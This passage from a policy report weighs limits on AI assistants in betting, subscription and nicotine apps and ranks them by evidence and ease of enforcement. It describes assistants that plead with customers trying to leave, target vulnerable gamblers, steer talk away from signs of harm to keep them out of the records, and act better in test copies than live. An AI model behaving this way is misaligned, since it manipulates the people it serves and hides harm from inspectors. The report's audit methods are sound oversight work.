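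A longer break triggered by a sign of trouble may do more. The review also describes a European gambling company that blocked customers for an hour after they made ten deposits in a day. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped depositing rose from 27% to 68% on the day of a break. Some may have stopped because they had run out of money. An embedded agent could undermine such a break by chatting about the next match until the hour was up, so the block should probably cover the agent too.

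### Do gamblers move to illegal sites?

The evidence is generally weak for gambling companies' frequent warning that strict rules will drive customers to illegal sites, which have no limits. The Gambling Commission found no sign of such a shift after the 2021 slot rules. In Norway, the share of people gambling on foreign websites rose from 3.6% to 4.2% after gambling machines disappeared, a tiny change compared with the fall in machine gambling.

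Livesley (2026), in the Gambling Commission update *Illegal gambling*, estimates how much time British consumers spend on illegal sites and sees no sustained growth over the 21 months to February 2026, a period that includes the introduction of the stake caps. The estimates are rough, partly because more people began using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide where web traffic comes from.

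However, the gamblers who do move to illegal sites may be those at greatest risk. *UKGC Study* (2026), a report on the Commission's analysis of bank data, says that 45% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual threshold for problem gambling. Of the same group, 91% also used licensed companies, so these customers mostly use illegal sites in addition to legal ones. In a spending experiment described in Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study*, 73% of online gamblers said they wouldn't shift money to unlicensed sites, while 8.5% consistently did, which also suggests that only a minority would move.

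The risk of driving gamblers to illegal sites also depends on the kind of rule. Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that people turn to these sites partly because they are wary of data checks or want sites outside the Gamstop self-exclusion scheme. Rules that demand bank statements are therefore more likely to push people away than rules that stop a bookmaker's assistant from pleading with them to stay. Few people would switch to an illegal casino because a licensed one stopped pleading, though some might switch to get more free bets.

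### Keeping agents out of nicotine products

The simplest limit on embedded agents would be to ban them from nicotine products and the apps that come with them. The ban would prevent Robin's half-price offer to a customer who is trying to quit, and an inspector wouldn't have to decide whether any particular reply was manipulative. No such product seems to be on sale yet, so there is no direct evidence that a ban would reduce harm, but a ban now would also cause little disruption. A ban after a few years of sales would take companions away from people who had grown attached to them, as Replika's update did.

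A seller might try to evade the ban by having another company run the chatbot, so the rule should cover any agent that a nicotine seller pays for, promotes or supplies with data about puffs and purchases. Regulators could check compliance by buying devices and trying the apps. The CDC Foundation's software for finding smart vapes in product listings could also search for listings that advertise conversational features.

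Sellers who already ignore the authorisation rules would probably ignore this one too. But a talking vape is likely to need a phone app or a remote server, so regulators could ask app stores to remove the app or hosting companies to shut down the server. Norway similarly restricts payments to foreign gambling companies.

A ban could also deprive smokers of useful help. Chatbots probably help some people quit, and one that knew exactly when its user vaped might help more. Lawmakers could exempt quitting apps that are independent of nicotine sellers, and require smart vapes to share puff counts with those apps if the user asks. Exempting sellers' own coaching chatbots would be riskier, because Puffpaw already presents a vape that pays tokens as a way to quit, and other companies could easily copy the idea. A seller that wants to offer coaching could first show in a trial that its customers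 use less nicotine overall, including from other devices.

### What an agent may learn from

Betting companies and subscription sellers will probably keep their assistants, so rules have to cover how companies build them. One rule would forbid companies from training or instructing an assistant to increase sales, use or conversation length. This would stop a bookmaker from training an assistant on whether customers bet within the hour, or instructing it to offer a bet on the next match.

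The rule would be easy to evade. A company could train on customers' thumbs-up ratings, which helped produce the flattering version of ChatGPT, or do no training and keep whichever version earns more in A/B tests. The rule would therefore also have to cover how companies choose between versions. Companies need to know their revenue, but they could withhold it from the team that chooses the version. That team would see only measures such as factual errors, complaints and how often customers got what they asked for.

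Inspectors could check the training data and the record of each decision to release a version. They would still depend on the company to hand over everything, and Amazon's slow response to the FTC shows that this can cause serious delays. A small seller that rents a model from a big developer may not know how the developer trained it, so it would be fairer to hold the seller responsible for its own instructions and tests, and to require the developer to disclose the signals it used in training.

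A second rule would stop companies from using conversations to choose promotions. If the man with the betting app mentioned that he gets paid on Friday, the bookmaker couldn't use that to send him a free bet on Friday evening. But companies should be allowed to use conversations to withhold promotions, since a customer who says he can't stop is giving them the information they need to protect him.

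A bookmaker could get round this rule by having the assistant turn each chat into a few labels, such as "paid on Fridays", and storing them with ordinary account data. An inspector could check for this by setting up pairs of test accounts with the same betting history and telling the assistant about payday from only one account in each pair. Suppose the two accounts get different Friday offers in 50 pairs, and the account where payday was mentioned gets the better offer in 35 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

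### Goodbyes and cancellations

A ban on appeals made as a customer tries to leave would target behaviour that experiments have measured. When a customer says goodbye, taps "log out" or asks to cancel, the assistant would not be allowed to respond with anything meant to keep them there. It would have to cancel a subscription on the first request.

The British ban on celebrating losses shows that a law listing forbidden tactics encourages companies to find others, as slot designers did with cheerful sounds. Oregon's ban on appeals to guilt and sympathy has the same weakness, because it probably still allows the curiosity hook. A safer rule would list what the assistant may do. It could let the assistant say goodbye, answer a question the customer has asked, and confirm the cancellation with the date of any final charge.

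Companies could respond to a rule about exits by changing the timing of their appeals. An assistant might learn that customers tend to leave after a certain kind of loss and appeal to them a minute earlier, or the company could send a push notification a minute after they leave. A ban on unrequested offers for 24 hours after a goodbye would cover the notification, but the earlier appeal is much harder to stop with this kind of rule.

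Some customers who try to cancel would welcome a discount, and others will cancel by mistake. The company could publish its discounts and let people undo a cancellation for a week or two. If a request is unclear, the assistant could ask once whether the customer wants to cancel now.

### Testing with 200 goodbyes

An inspector can test this rule by opening accounts and sending the assistant 200 scripted goodbyes. If the assistant makes an appeal in a proportion *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no appeals in 200 independent tries is *(1 − p)²⁰⁰*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. If the inspector sees no appeals, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries, here 3/200, approximates this bound.

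Flourish passed a test of this size in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, so its true rate of appeals in response to goodbyes like those in the audit is probably below 1.5%. At that rate, a bookmaker whose customers say goodbye a million times a month could still make up to 15,000 appeals a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 conversations without an appeal, which a program could run in a day. If the law bans these appeals outright, a single clear example proves a violation, so the inspector doesn't need to estimate a rate.

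Like other tests on average customers, this one can miss behaviour aimed at vulnerable people. Suppose 2% of a bookmaker's customers are trying to stop, and the assistant makes an appeal in 60% of their goodbyes but never to anyone else. If the inspector copied the histories of 200 randomly chosen customers, only about four of them would be trying to stop, and there would be a 9% chance of finding no appeals. If the inspector instead tested five goodbyes using the histories of customers who were trying to stop, that chance would fall to 1%.

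The inspector should therefore write some profiles that look vulnerable. One might show deposits that grow after each loss, logins at 3 a.m. and a message from last week about wanting to quit. A comparison profile would show a £10 bet every Saturday. Both customers would then send the same message saying they are leaving. If the assistant urges the first customer to stay but lets the second go, that is strong evidence of targeting. It would be better to base the profiles on real histories with the names removed than to invent them, because an assistant may have learned to react to details that an inspector wouldn't think to include.

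Regulators can't cheaply create these histories on live accounts. ProPublica's reporter lost $10,000 building one. The law could instead require companies to load test histories into a copy of the assistant. A company might supply a copy that behaves better than the live assistant, so the inspector would have to compare the copy's replies with those the live assistant gave similar customers.

### Offers after signs of harm

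Britain's existing rule on marketing to customers at risk lets each company decide what counts as a strong sign of harm. A tougher rule would have the regulator list some signs that always count, such as saying "I can't stop" or making ten deposits in a day. For a set period after any of these signs, the assistant couldn't make offers or mention a bet unless the customer asked about one. If the rule banned only offers, a bookmaker could claim that a remark about betting on a match was just conversation.

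British operators already automate most of the contacts they make with customers about their gambling. According to the Gambling Commission's market data, they made 5.2 million such contacts in early 2026, 32% more than a year before, while the number of direct contacts fell by 9%. Bookmakers may well use conversational agents for these contacts next.

An assistant could learn to change the subject whenever a customer mentions stopping, so that no sign of harm appears in the records. To detect this, an inspector would have to read a random sample of conversations instead of only those the company had flagged.

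### Labels and logs

Disclosure rules are the easiest to check but probably the least effective. Most customers already know that the assistant is software, and labels didn't significantly reduce sponsored choices in the e-book experiment. A more specific notice, such as "You got this offer because you are £60 down," might work better. But customers may stop reading it after seeing it many times, and nobody appears to have tested it in a betting app.

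Most of the other rules require companies to keep their conversations and let inspectors read them. A company could delete the worst ones, but the 200 scripted goodbyes can help detect this. If it deletes 5% of its conversations at random, there is almost no chance that all 200 will still be in the log. But if it deletes only real customers' complaints, the scripted goodbyes will all remain, so customers should also be able to download their own transcripts.

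Small companies may object to the cost of these requirements. Storing chat logs would add little to it, since a company with 10,000 chats a day, each about 1,000 words long, would produce about 20 gigabytes of text a year. Protecting the logs would cost more, because customers may have discussed debts or thoughts of suicide. The regulator could reduce the cost by providing the test scripts, requiring logs to be kept for only a year or two, and reading random samples with names removed. Exempting small companies completely would be unwise, because many unusual vapes come from small brands.

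### Ranking the limits

The table ranks the limits by both how good the evidence is and how easily a regulator could enforce them. The order is a judgement, and it would change if someone ran a trial of a selling assistant.

| Limit | Evidence that it would reduce harm | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory loss limits | Fairly good: they cap losses directly, though Norway's recent improvement has several possible causes | Easy with one operator, harder with many |
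| No exit-timed appeals, and cancellation on first request | Fairly good that appeals delay exits; none yet on betting or vaping | Easy with scripted goodbyes |
| Enforced breaks of at least 15 minutes | Fairly good for longer pauses, but no effect on later stakes | Easy |
| No offers after signs of harm | Indirect: calls to Norway's biggest losers reduced betting | Moderate, with logs and a fixed list of signs |
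| Slower games and lower stakes | Weak: small changes without a comparison group | Easy for numbers, harder for words like "celebrate" |
| No sales or engagement signal | Indirect: mostly from simulated users and chat apps | Hard |
| No agents in nicotine products | No direct evidence | Easy for authorised products, hard for the rest |
| No use of conversations for promotions | No direct evidence | Hard, though paired accounts help |
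| Disclosure | Weak: labels made little difference to shoppers | Very easy |

Norway's removal of slot machines has better evidence behind it than most of these limits. The table leaves it out because Norway removed the gambling product itself, whereas a ban on betting assistants would leave the bets in place. The table also leaves out log-keeping, which doesn't prevent harm by itself. A regulator would still need to require logs early, because the rules on training, promotions and signs of harm would be very hard to enforce without them.
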